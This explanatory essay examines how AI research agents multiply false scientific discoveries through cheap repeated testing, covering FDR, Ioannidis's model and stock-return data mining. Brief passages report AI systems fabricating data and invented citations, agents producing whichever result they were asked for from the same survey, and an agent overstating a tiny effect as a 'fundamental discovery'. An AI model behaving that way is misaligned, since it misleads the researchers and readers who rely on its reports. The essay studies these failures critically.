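# Automated AI Research Assistants and the Risk of Mass-Produced False Discoveries

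## What a false discovery is and what AI research assistants do

A false discovery is a reported finding of an effect that does not exist. Statistical testing produces some even when researchers are honest and make no mistakes, because chance variation in data sometimes looks like an effect. The number of false discoveries depends on how many hypotheses researchers test and which results they report. For most of the history of statistics, the labour of running each analysis limited the number of tests. AI research assistants have removed much of that labour. They are language models that propose hypotheses, write and run analysis code, read the results and decide what to try next. Finance offers a precedent for what may follow. Researchers in that field searched the same historical record of stock prices for decades and reported hundreds of patterns that seemed to predict returns.

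### One test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a memory-training app changes exam scores. The null hypothesis is that the app has no effect. She picks 200 pupils at random to use the app and leaves another 200 without it. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. On the exam, the pupils with the app average 2.3 points more than the others.

Two random groups would differ a little even if the app were useless. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance difference, and here it is √(10²/200 + 10²/200), or 1 point. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the t-statistic, 2.3. The p-value, here about 0.02, is the probability of getting a t-statistic at least this far from zero in either direction if the null hypothesis were true. Many fields call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a t-statistic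 of about 2.

A p-value of 0.02 means that if the app were useless, data at least this extreme would occur 2% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 2% chance that the app is useless, because the calculation already assumes that it is. Working out the probability that the finding is true also requires the prior, which is the share of all tested hypotheses that are true.

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect that exists. If the app really adds 2 points, an experiment of this size will give a significant result only slightly more than half the time, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the app does nothing. With 400 pupils in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.7 and power rises to about 81%.

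All of this assumes a single analysis, fixed in advance. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) emphasise in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that a p-value is conditional on the analysis that produced it. It describes how that analysis would behave on fresh samples of data and does not account for how many other analyses the researcher tried first.

### Many tests

Three quantities describe how often testing goes wrong, and people often confuse them.

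The false positive rate is the chance that a single test of a non-existent effect comes out significant. For a valid test with a threshold of 0.05, it is at most 5%.

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a batch of tests. For m independent tests of non-existent effects at threshold α, it equals 1 − (1 − α)^m. At a threshold of 0.05, this is about 23% for five tests, 64% for twenty, and more than 99% for a hundred. Tests that share data are usually correlated, which changes these percentages but not the average number of false positives, which is still one for twenty tests of non-existent effects at 0.05.

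The false discovery rate (FDR) concerns only the findings that someone reports. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, gives the standard definition:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

R is the number of results declared significant, V is the number of those that are false, and E is the average over many repetitions of the whole exercise. If a batch of tests yields four significant results and one is false, the proportion for that batch is a quarter. The max(R, 1) in the denominator avoids division by zero, so a batch with no significant results counts as zero.

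The three numbers can differ widely. In the earlier example of twenty tests of non-existent effects, the false positive rate is 5% for each test, while the family-wise error rate and the FDR are both 64%. These two are equal because every significant result in such a batch is false. When some of the effects are real, the FDR is lower than the family-wise error rate, but it can still be many times the false positive rate. Sargsyan simulated an automated system that tested two thousand hypotheses, each at the 0.05 threshold, and 41% of its reported discoveries were false. Someone who reads "significant at the 5% level" and concludes that about 5% of such findings are wrong has mistaken the false positive rate for the FDR.

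### How an AI research assistant works

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines AI agents as language models connected to tools and run in a loop. An earlier system, a "robot scientist" from the 2000s named Adam, generated hypotheses about yeast genetics, ran the experiments and interpreted the results, but engineers had fixed its model of the organism, its assays and its search space in advance. Language models need much less of this preparation because they can write new code for whatever they try next.

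OpenScientist, an open-source system for biomedical research, is a fairly typical example. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) describe how it works. A scientist types in a question and usually uploads a dataset. The agent then runs for several iterations, ten by default. In each one it reviews the question and the findings so far, writes and runs Python code for new analyses, searches the biomedical literature and reads relevant abstracts. It saves the updated findings to a file, and the next iteration starts from there. After the last iteration it writes a report from the file.

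One of the team's trials shows how the steps connect. The dataset recorded gene activity in human brain cells, some of which contained the tangles of tau protein found in Alzheimer's disease. The team asked how a cell's system for maintaining and disposing of proteins changes when tangles appear, particularly what happens to the acidity of lysosomes, the compartments that digest waste. The team left the choice of genes and methods to the agent. It assembled a list of genes, compared cells with and without tangles, and found raised activity in several parts of the pump that acidifies lysosomes. Prompted by this result, it consulted the literature on the pump and, over several iterations, proposed a mechanism involving lower activity in other lysosomal channels, which it called a "fundamental discovery".

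When an expert recomputed the gene-activity changes, the results matched the agent's figures almost exactly (a correlation of 0.983), so the arithmetic was sound. The statistical problem is that each result influenced what the agent tested next on the same data, which statisticians call adaptive analysis. Roberts and colleagues list the lack of any multiple-testing correction across iterations among the system's failings. Without that correction, a p-value from the eighth iteration looks the same as one from an experiment with a single planned test.

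Other systems automate more or less of the process. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) reduces the loop to a few steps: the agent proposes a script, runs it against a fixed scoring rule, keeps it if the score improves, otherwise returns to the best earlier script, and logs the attempt. In each of Shin's three searches for a better economic forecasting method, the agent made between 201 and 232 attempts. An ordinary search covers options set in advance, such as which variables to include in a regression. The agent rewrites the code itself, so the range of possible specifications (complete sets of analysis choices) has no obvious limit. The best of two hundred noisy scores will partly reflect luck on that particular sample.

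The AI Scientist, a system for machine-learning research, also chooses the hypothesis. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), by Chris Lu and colleagues, reports that the system builds an archive of research ideas within a subfield the user names and discards those too close to existing literature. It then runs the experiments and writes a conference-style paper, which another model reviews. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) presents a newer system that runs several research agents in parallel under one controller and checks their work against a rubric at each stage.

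AutoDiscovery, from the Seattle research institute Ai2, can start from a dataset without a research question. It generates hypotheses, tests them and uses the results to generate more. A session can run up to 500 experiments, according to The AI Economy's *Ai2’s AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data*. If 500 hypotheses were all false and each was tested at a significance threshold of 0.05, about 25 would still come out significant. AutoDiscovery gives priority to findings that are surprising and that recur across analyses, rather than just listing significant results. In August 2026 Ai2 reported that the system had found a stronger immune signature than expected in invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer long thought unresponsive to immunotherapy. Researchers then confirmed the pattern in an independent set of patients and in laboratory analysis of tumour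 samples.

### Fraud, coding errors and trivial results

A false discovery is a reported effect that does not exist. Fraud or a bug can produce one, but it can also occur without either.

Fraud involves an intention to deceive, usually with invented or altered data. Language models have also made up data. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the developers of the AI Scientist and Denario, a similar system, documented fabricated data and invented citations from the models then available. It is hard to attribute intention to a model, but as with human fabrication, the remedy is to check whether the data are real.

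Coding and data-handling errors are also detectable. In early runs on an Alzheimer's dataset, OpenScientist read empty cells as zeros, so it counted people with no brain-scan result as people whose scans showed no amyloid, the protein that builds up in the disease. It also treated duplicate records as separate patients. The team found these mistakes by running the analysis ten times and auditing the output, then fixed them with clearer instructions and a cleaned dataset.

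An audit of that kind will not catch a false discovery that arose by chance. The data are real, the code works correctly, and anyone who reruns it gets the same statistically significant result. Detecting the error requires new data, or at least a record of what else the analyst tried.

A true result can also be too small to matter. In the study of tau tangles, OpenScientist included the gene TMEM175 in its proposed mechanism because the difference between cells was statistically significant. The log2 fold change was −0.018, meaning the gene was about 1.2% less active. With enough observations, a test will detect effects of almost any size. But the cells came from only eight donors, and the analysis did not account for the similarity between cells from the same donor. Ignoring that similarity usually makes standard errors too small, so the TMEM175 difference may not be real.

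### Four ways of searching

Researchers had names for the habits that multiply false discoveries well before AI agents existed. The app experiment can illustrate all of them.

P-hacking means trying several analyses of the same data and reporting one because its result is statistically significant. For example, a researcher studying pupils finds no overall difference, then drops those who missed lessons, adjusts for last year's marks, looks at mathematics alone, and publishes only the mathematics result.

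The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken use the phrase "garden of forking paths" for the many defensible ways to analyze a dataset. Having these options can bias results unintentionally. This can happen even when an analyst runs only one analysis, if looking at the data influenced which analysis seemed sensible.

HARKing is short for hypothesising after the results are known. The researcher notices that the app seems to help left-handed girls, thinks of an explanation, and writes the paper as though she had set out to test it.

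Data mining here means testing many candidate patterns on the same data and keeping those that look strong. For example, a researcher studying an app might compare the group that used it with the other participants on 300 recorded traits and report the five largest differences. This does little harm if she reports all 300 comparisons and treats the five as leads for a new experiment.

### What an automated analysis costs

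Each of these habits used to take time, but Miao and colleagues found that AI agents need little. Each agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model, analyzed an existing dataset in ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, with access to the results of all earlier rounds. At the end it chose one of the hundred specifications to report as its finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or roughly 1.6 cents per specification.

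At that price, twenty specifications cost about 32 cents. The 64% figure does not apply exactly, because specifications fitted to one dataset tend to give related answers, and an agent that adapts its choices to earlier results can make a false positive more likely than twenty tests chosen blindly would. But cost no longer limits the number of attempts in practice. A typical OpenScientist run costs less than $10, and the scientists who tried it estimated that each analysis saved them weeks to months.

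Some automated research costs more. ScientistTwo, a Google system that tries to improve on published machine-learning methods, cost about $3,800 per problem on average, according to a cost analysis that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite. Automated research costs least where the data already exist and the work is fitting one more model to them, as in survey research, much of epidemiology and the study of stock returns. Those are also the fields where it is easiest to search the same data repeatedly and hardest for a reader to tell that this has happened.

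These figures also don't include the work of checking the output. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of agents to work on theoretical problems in optimisation and physical science, and within a few weeks had more notes, drafts and proofs than they could read. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and estimated that a full review would take them months.

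## How cheap hypothesis generation changes the share of findings that are false

If AI research assistants test a hundred times as many hypotheses as people do now, they will produce roughly a hundred times as many false findings, but the share of findings that are false will not necessarily rise. That share depends on which hypotheses researchers test and how many chances they give each one to come out positive. A reader needs to know the share to decide whether to believe a published result.

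### The number and the share

Suppose a proportion π of the hypotheses a field tests are true (the prior), and each hypothesis gets one test with false positive rate α. False positives then make up α(1 − π) of all tests, and correct detections make up (power)π. The false discovery rate is the false positives divided by the total of the two:

FDR = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + (power)π]

With many tests, this ratio is practically the same as the averaged definition in the previous section.

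If a field tests 1,000 hypotheses with a prior of 10%, 100 are true and 900 are false. With a power of 0.8 and α = 0.05, 80 of the true hypotheses and 45 of the false ones produce significant results. The field reports 125 findings, and 36% of them are false.

If AI agents test 100,000 hypotheses with the same prior, they report 8,000 true findings and 4,500 false ones. The share of findings that are false is still 36%, because the number of tests cancels out of the formula. The table gives this case and four others, all with α = 0.05 and a power of 0.8 per test.

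| Case | True findings | False findings | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hypotheses, prior 10% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 100,000 hypotheses, prior 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 36% |
| 1,000 hypotheses, prior 30% | 240 | 35 | 13% |
| 1,000 hypotheses, prior 1% | 8 | about 50 | 86% |
| 1,000 hypotheses, prior 10%, ten independent tries each | 100 | 361 | 78% |

In *The Certainty Bound*, Pollanen (2026) writes the same relation in odds. The odds that a significant finding is true equal the prior odds multiplied by power/α, which is 16 in these examples. With a prior of 10%, a significant result raises the odds from 1:9 to 16:9. Power cannot exceed 1, so at α = 0.05 the multiplier cannot exceed 20, however large the sample. At least 31% of significant findings are therefore false when the prior is 10%, and at least 83% when it is 1%.

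### A lower prior

The prior covers only the hypotheses people choose to test, not every hypothesis they could think of. Pollanen suggests priors of about 30% for clinical trials that follow promising earlier trials, 5 to 15% for exploratory experiments in social psychology, and one in 100,000 for genome-wide scans.

Cheap testing could lower the prior. A researcher who needs a year for each study will pick a hypothesis with a good chance of being true. When a test costs a few cents, hypotheses with a 1% chance are also worth testing, and there are far more of them. Suppose people continue to test 1,000 hypotheses at a prior of 10% while agents test another 10,000 at a prior of 1%. The agents find 80 true effects, as many as the people do, but they also report 495 false ones. The false share of all reported findings rises from 36% to 77%, even though every test was valid and run only once.

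This is a prediction about how people will use the tools. Agents that were good at screening hypotheses before testing them would instead raise the prior probability that a tested hypothesis is true.

### More tries, and tries that nobody reports

In the last row of the table, the prior stays at 10% and each hypothesis gets ten independent tries. The chance that a false hypothesis produces at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, so 361 of the 900 false hypotheses do. Nearly all of the 100 true hypotheses do too. Compared with single tests, the extra tries add 20 true findings and 316 false ones.

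The figures for a real search would differ, because specifications fitted to one dataset are not independent. As the number of tries grows, every hypothesis eventually yields a significant result, whether or not it is true. The share of findings that are false then reaches 1 − π, here 90%, which is the share of hypotheses that were false to begin with. Pollanen shows that unlimited specification search drives the multiplier down to 1 in this way. As samples grow in observational studies, an unmeasured confounder has the same effect.

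Extra tries do much less damage if the reader knows about them. A reader who knew that each hypothesis had ten tries could insist on p < 0.005 for each try, which would lower the false share in this example to about 31%. If readers see only the reported p-value, they cannot tell whether 36% or 78% of the findings in a literature are false. The same problem arises if ten laboratories each have an agent run one honest test of the same hypothesis, and only the laboratory with a significant result writes it up.

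Replication rates do not show which of these causes is at work. Pollanen assumes a prior of 10% and power of 35% for psychology before its recent reforms. The formula then predicts that 56% of significant findings are false and that 36% should replicate, which is the rate the Open Science Collaboration reported in 2015 after repeating 100 studies. But the formula also gives 56% for a prior of 20% if p-hacking raises the false positive rate to 11%.

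### Ioannidis's model and its bias term

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this way of reasoning about whole fields widely known. Ioannidis calculated the positive predictive value, the probability that a significant finding is true, which is 1 minus the FDR. He wrote R for the ratio of true to false hypotheses, so π = R/(R + 1), and β for the chance of missing a true effect, so power is 1 − β.

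His main addition was a bias term, u. It is the proportion of analyses that would not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings anyway, for example by excluding inconvenient patients, redefining the outcome or reporting selectively. Bias raises the false positive rate from α to α + u(1 − α), and it raises the chance of reporting a true effect from 1 − β to 1 − β + uβ. The probability that a finding is true becomes:

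PPV = (1 − β + uβ)R / [(1 − β + uβ)R + α + u(1 − α)]

In the example with 1,000 hypotheses and a 10% prior, u = 0.1 gives 82 true findings and about 131 false ones, an FDR of 61%. With u = 0.3, the FDR is 78%, the same as for ten independent tries. Better tests do not remove this kind of error. A test with perfect power and no chance errors would find all 100 true effects, but with u = 0.1 researchers would still report 90 false ones.

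Ioannidis also worked through a search of 100,000 gene variants for links with schizophrenia, of which about ten are real. With 60% power, a variant that just passes p = 0.05 has a 12 in 10,000 chance of being a real association. Bias of 0.1 cuts that to 4.4 in 10,000. He gave a separate formula for n independent teams who study the same question, where at least one reports success:

PPV = R(1 − β^n) / [R + 1 − (1 − α)^n − Rβ^n]

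For ten teams, a 10% prior and 80% power, this again makes 78% of the findings false. In the gene search it puts the chance that a finding is real at about 2.5 in 10,000. (The essay prints 1.5, which its own formula does not reproduce.)

Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected to the claim in the title in a reply also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. They agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular. In their view, the model weakens the evidence from every study, even meta-analyses, so severely that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Ioannidis (2007) replied under the same title that the findings in his examples had anywhere from a 0.1% to an 85% chance of being true, and that most findings from small or non-randomised studies would probably be false even without bias. A later article, *Are most published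 research findings false in a continuous universe?*, notes that critics have also attacked the model's pessimistic assumptions. It describes a framework in which every hypothesis is either true or false, whereas real effects come in all sizes.

Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about π and u, which nobody observes directly. Whether the word "most" in the title is right therefore depends on the values a reader finds plausible. The argument about AI does not require that most findings be false, because a lower prior or more hidden tries will raise the false share for any plausible starting values.

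### Phantom evidence

A significant p-value is only one of the things that persuade people. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, extend the argument to anything a reader finds convincing, such as a fluent paper, a realistic image or a gallery of successful examples. They measure the strength of the evidence by a likelihood ratio:

Λ = Pr(convincing | true) / Pr(convincing | false)

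Multiplying the prior odds by Λ gives the odds that a convincing claim is true. If "convincing" means "significant", Λ is power/α and the formula is the same as before. The numerator of Λ, the chance that a true claim looks convincing, is often close to 1 because a well-presented true result usually convinces people. Most of the variation is therefore in the denominator, the chance that a false claim looks convincing. Developers train language models to write text that people find plausible, which raises this chance unless the training also checks whether the text is true.

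Selective reporting further raises the chance that a false claim looks convincing, which is the denominator of Λ. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's running example, a true claim looks convincing 90% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, so Λ is 45. At a 10% prior, 17% of convincing claims would be false. If a researcher runs 20 independent analyses and shows only the best, the chance that a false claim produces a convincing result rises to 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. Λ then falls to 2.7, and the false share rises to 77%. After about 35 analyses, a false claim is more likely than not to produce a convincing result.

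Leakage means that information from the data used for the final test has already entered the analysis. For example, an agent might choose its variables using the full dataset and then test them on part of it. The chance that a false claim looks convincing in a single analysis then becomes (1 − λ)γ + λr, where γ is the chance in a clean analysis, λ is the degree of leakage, and r is the chance that a contaminated analysis succeeds when there is no effect. If λ is 0.1 and r is 0.5, this chance rises from 2% to 6.8%. With 20 analyses the denominator reaches 76%, so Λ is about 1.2 and 88% of convincing claims are false. A correction for multiple testing can account for the 20 analyses, but correcting for leakage requires independent data.

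Polishing a result cannot add information about the world, because all of that information comes from the original measurements. Later processing can only preserve it or lose it. Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate this with systems that reconstruct what a person is seeing from brain scans. An image generator makes the pictures look realistic even when the brain signal contributes almost nothing. If reconstructions are judged on realism, genuine ones might pass 95% of the time and spurious ones 90%, so Λ is only about 1.06. Λ rises to 90 if a reconstruction must identify the true image among 100 candidates, and the pass rates are, say, 90% and 1%.

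The percentages in these examples are illustrative, and the brain-scan case comes from the two researchers' earlier work. They acknowledge that the mathematics is Bayes's theorem and that an analyst often cannot say how many independent analyses a project contained. Still, people can measure the denominator by running the entire procedure on data known to contain no effect (a negative control).

### Whether AI proposes better hypotheses

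All of this could matter less if AI systems chose better hypotheses than people do. Raising the prior from 10% to 30% cuts the FDR from 36% to 13%. A higher prior would help a great deal but would not fully offset a long search, since ten independent tries at a 30% prior still give an FDR of 48%.

The most favourable evidence comes from a setting where the truth of every hypothesis is known. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) used NAS-Bench-201, a table of test results for a family of small neural networks. They asked models to propose claims of the form "this change to the network helps more when that other part has this setting", then looked up the answers. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 11.4% are true. When models proposed ten claims at a time, the share that were true was 79% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 87% for Claude Opus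 5.5 and 69% for GPT-6 Astra. At a prior of 79%, a single test at the 0.05 level would give an FDR of about 2%, and even ten tries would give only about 10%.

That comparison is with claims picked at random, so it doesn't show how the models compare with human experts. The benchmark also dates from 2020, so the models may have learned from published work on it. But the models did much better than blind search, so multiplying the number of possible hypotheses by α overstates how many false findings a capable agent will report.

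In another part of the same study, however, Yang and Shi had an automated optimiser rewrite the instructions for proposing claims to raise an AI judge's scores for novelty and quality. The scores rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46 to 68% across three models and two benchmarks. For Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, it fell from 79% to 43%. The new instructions banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious", and those were the kinds most often true. These results come from one set of instructions produced by one optimisation run. But journals also reward surprise, and an agent that aims for it may lose much of its advantage in the prior.

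Models can also screen ideas before anyone tests them. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 AI-written ideas for changing machine-learning programs, half meant to improve the score and half meant to worsen it. They ran the experiments and asked five models to predict the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). If 10% of hypotheses were true, a filter that was right 82% of the time about both true and false ones would raise that share to about 34% among the hypotheses it passed. This estimate is optimistic for other sciences, because the models could read the code and knew the program's current score, and accuracy varied widely between tasks.

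Most scientific hypotheses can't be checked against a table of known answers, so researchers have asked experts to judge them instead. The largest such audit, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), started from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A model extracted the research puzzle and background from each paper, and the team removed passages that gave away the authors' hypotheses. They gave the rest to 26 language models, which proposed new hypotheses. The papers' authors then rated up to five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. After quality checks, the team had 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

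Average ratings were near the middle of the nine-point scale in every field and lowest in the social sciences. The audit cannot show whether AI raises or lowers the prior, because the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, did not rate human hypotheses under the same conditions, and were only giving opinions about untested claims.

Bao and colleagues' results give reasons to doubt AI judges as filters. They compared the ratings of three AI judges with those of scientists, and the correlation never exceeded 0.35 on any dimension. The judges placed almost every idea in the upper middle of the scale, including ideas that the scientists rated harshly. But these models were older than the ones Bansal and colleagues used, and agreeing with an expert is a different task from predicting a measured outcome.

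The audit also found that AI systems rarely propose that an expected effect is absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors proposed such a hypothesis, no model did. If agents choose most of a field's questions, fewer studies may set out to show that a reported effect does not exist.

Agents may also converge on the same questions. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found that AI-generated ideas were 7.5% less spread out within a research area than human papers. If agents do converge, many laboratories using similar ones would resemble the ten teams in Ioannidis's formula, all testing the same question. However, Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as diverse as those of human authors.

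Carrying out ideas is a more direct way to compare them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing and randomly assigned each an idea, 24 from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Before the experiments, reviewers scored the expected effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.0 out of 10 and that of the human ideas at 4.8. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8.

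The drop was significantly larger for AI ideas on all four measures that the team scored both before and after. The final difference between the groups is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as an independent observation, but on none if each project counts once. The second analysis is sounder, because several reviewers scored the same project. The experiment therefore shows that those AI ideas looked better than they turned out to be, but not that they were worse than human ones. It also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations old.

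Comparisons with newer models have not settled the matter. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that, in blind review, AI proposals trailed papers from 2026 by 20 points on expected success but only 4 on presentation. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success. Finished papers are a demanding comparison, though, because researchers have already dropped many ideas that failed. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), human reviewers found little difference in overall quality between proposals from people working with AI and proposals from people working with each other. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested human ideas alongside methods from AI agents, but does not treat this as a direct comparison because the people could not revise their ideas after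 seeing results.

Together, the studies support giving AI hypotheses a higher prior than those from blind data mining, at least in machine learning. None shows that AI hypotheses in medicine, psychology or economics are true more often than human ones.

### The cost of checking

The number of false findings matters even when their share stays the same, because someone has to check them. If researchers repeated each of the 125 significant results from the first example once, on fresh data and with the same power, about 64 true findings and 2 false ones would be significant again, and the FDR would fall from 36% to about 3%. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) argued in response to Ioannidis that a little replication greatly raises the probability that a finding is true. It also cited a survey of reported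 links between genes and common diseases, in which only 6 of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

In this example, researchers run about two replications for every true finding they confirm. With ten hidden tries per hypothesis, they would need about six. If the prior were instead 1%, they would need about nine. If agents test 100,000 hypotheses at the original 10% prior, researchers would still need about two replications per confirmed finding, but they would have 12,500 results to replicate. A field with the staff and money for 125 replications would leave 99% of those results unchecked.

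AI agents cut the cost of analysis much more than the cost of new measurements. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) contrasts data analysis with programming. A coding agent can test each program and discard those that fail, so repeated attempts narrow the options. An agent analysing a fixed dataset has no comparable test of whether its claim is true, and further attempts tend to produce additional plausible explanations of the same data. Mathematics is closer to programming because a proof checker can reject invalid proofs with almost no effort, although people must still confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant.

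Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and told both to use defensible methods. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no relationship. Both agents delivered. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second reported a difference of almost zero (p = 0.855). The results conflict less than the p-values suggest, because the first agent's estimate falls within the second's confidence interval, which runs from −0.05 to +0.06 in the same units. A reader who saw only one of the reports could not make this comparison. Further analysis of the same survey could not establish whether vitamin D affects depression, which would take an experiment in which some people receive vitamin D and others do not.

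## Data mining and the growth of stock return anomalies

Finance researchers were running large numbers of easy tests on the same data decades before AI agents existed. Most studies of American shares use two databases, CRSP for prices and Compustat for company accounts. Once a researcher has the data and a working program, testing another pattern means changing a few lines of code. Checking the result on new data is much harder. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, point out that a genuine test needs future data, which often takes years to accumulate, whereas a laboratory scientist can run another experiment.

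In *Data-Snooping Biases in Financial Analysis*, Lo (1994) considered finance especially exposed to data snooping (an older name for data mining) because so many studies use the same datasets. He added that effects almost too small to notice can make a large difference to investment performance. An extra percentage point of return each year for thirty years leaves an investor with about a third more money, so even patterns barely distinguishable from noise are worth looking for.

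Researchers also have more to gain from positive results than from negative ones. Harvey and colleagues note that finance journals rarely publish failed predictors or replications of successful ones. In *A Census of the Factor Zoo*, Harvey and Liu (2019) write that sellers of investment products routinely cite published backtests, which simulate how a strategy would have performed in the past.

### How researchers test an anomaly

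An anomaly, or return predictor, is a pattern in stock returns that standard asset pricing models do not explain. In the simplest of these models, the capital asset pricing model, a stock's expected return depends only on how strongly the stock moves with the market.

Suppose a researcher suspects that companies whose inventories grow quickly later have poor returns. The usual test is a portfolio sort. At the end of each June, she ranks all companies by recent inventory growth and divides them into ten equal groups, called deciles. She then simulates buying the decile with the slowest growth and selling short the decile with the fastest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Each month, she subtracts the return on the fast growers from the return on the slow growers.

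After 40 years she has 480 monthly differences. If they average 0.4% with a standard deviation of 4%, the standard error is 4/√480, or 0.18%, and the t-statistic is 2.2. A difference of 0.4% a month is nearly 5% a year, which most investors would consider large. Even so, if the true average were 0.4%, a test on ten years of data would detect it only about 20% of the time, and a test on 40 years about 59%.

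Researchers usually then check whether known predictors explain the result. They regress the monthly differences on the returns of portfolios built from those predictors, then compute a t-statistic for alpha, the average return left unexplained.

A portfolio sort involves many choices. The researcher can use ten groups or five, weight companies equally or by market value, and set the boundaries between groups using all stocks or only those on the New York Stock Exchange, where companies tend to be larger. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, show how much these choices matter. They combined accounting items in thousands of ways and kept 17,074 signals with enough data to test. With ten groups and equal weights, 7,102 signals produced significant return differences at the 5% level. Only 1,249 of these were also significant with five groups. The number then fell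 to 808 with New York Stock Exchange boundaries, to 640 with weighting by market value, and to 183 after an adjustment for six known factors.

If none of the signals had any value, testing each once would give about 854 significant results on average. The initial 7,102 is far more than that, but the number due to chance could vary widely because signals built from the same accounts tend to succeed or fail together. More than 90% of the initial successes disappeared when the method of sorting and weighting changed.

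### The best of many worthless strategies

Investors often compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. The annual version is:

SR = (μ/σ)√q

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for one period, and q is the number of periods in a year. The inventory strategy pays for its purchases with its short sales, so its return is already an excess return. Its annual Sharpe ratio is (0.4/4)√12, or 0.35. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of years gives the t-statistic again, 0.35 × √40 = 2.2. *Backtesting*, another article by Harvey and Liu, uses this conversion to apply multiple-testing corrections to trading strategies.

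A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over ten years will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√10, or 0.32. A ratio near 1 would be rare for any one worthless strategy, but it is the expected result for the best of a thousand. The table gives the expected results for the best of several independent, worthless strategies.

| Strategies tried | Largest t-statistic | Best Sharpe ratio, 5 years | Best Sharpe ratio, 10 years | Best Sharpe ratio, 50 years |
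|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected largest value among N independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

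Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The result is always below √(2 ln N), so it rises slowly as N grows. Going from 1,000 strategies to 10,000 adds only about 0.2 to the best ten-year Sharpe ratio. A strong enough pattern can therefore stand out even after a very large search.

Bailey and colleagues also calculated that, with five years of data, the expected best Sharpe ratio among worthless strategies reaches 1 after 45 independent attempts. The chance that at least one worthless strategy reaches 1 is about 44% after 45 attempts, and it takes about 235 attempts to raise it to 95%. Their warning that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1 is therefore too strong.

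All these figures assume that the strategies are independent. Two trading rules that differ only in whether they average prices over 50 days or 51 will make almost the same trades, so a thousand real strategies may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

### Early warnings and the reality check

Economists knew about the problem long before the number of published anomalies took off. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1999) mentions that in 1933 Alfred Cowles used a simple simulation to assess the best record among 24 financial forecasting services. It also quotes a 1970 warning from Jensen and Bennington, who were sure that with enough computer time they could find a trading rule that "works" on a table of random numbers, as long as they could test it on the same table. By the 1990s the standard example was the investment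 manager David Leinweber's search of a United Nations CD-ROM, in which he found that the best predictor of the S&P 500 stock index was butter production in Bangladesh.

In 1990 Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay analyzed how sorting stocks into portfolios can magnify the bias from data mining. Any stock's average return over a period includes some luck. If a researcher chooses a characteristic because it was correlated with returns in the same data, it will probably also be correlated with that luck, and sorting on it will group lucky stocks together.

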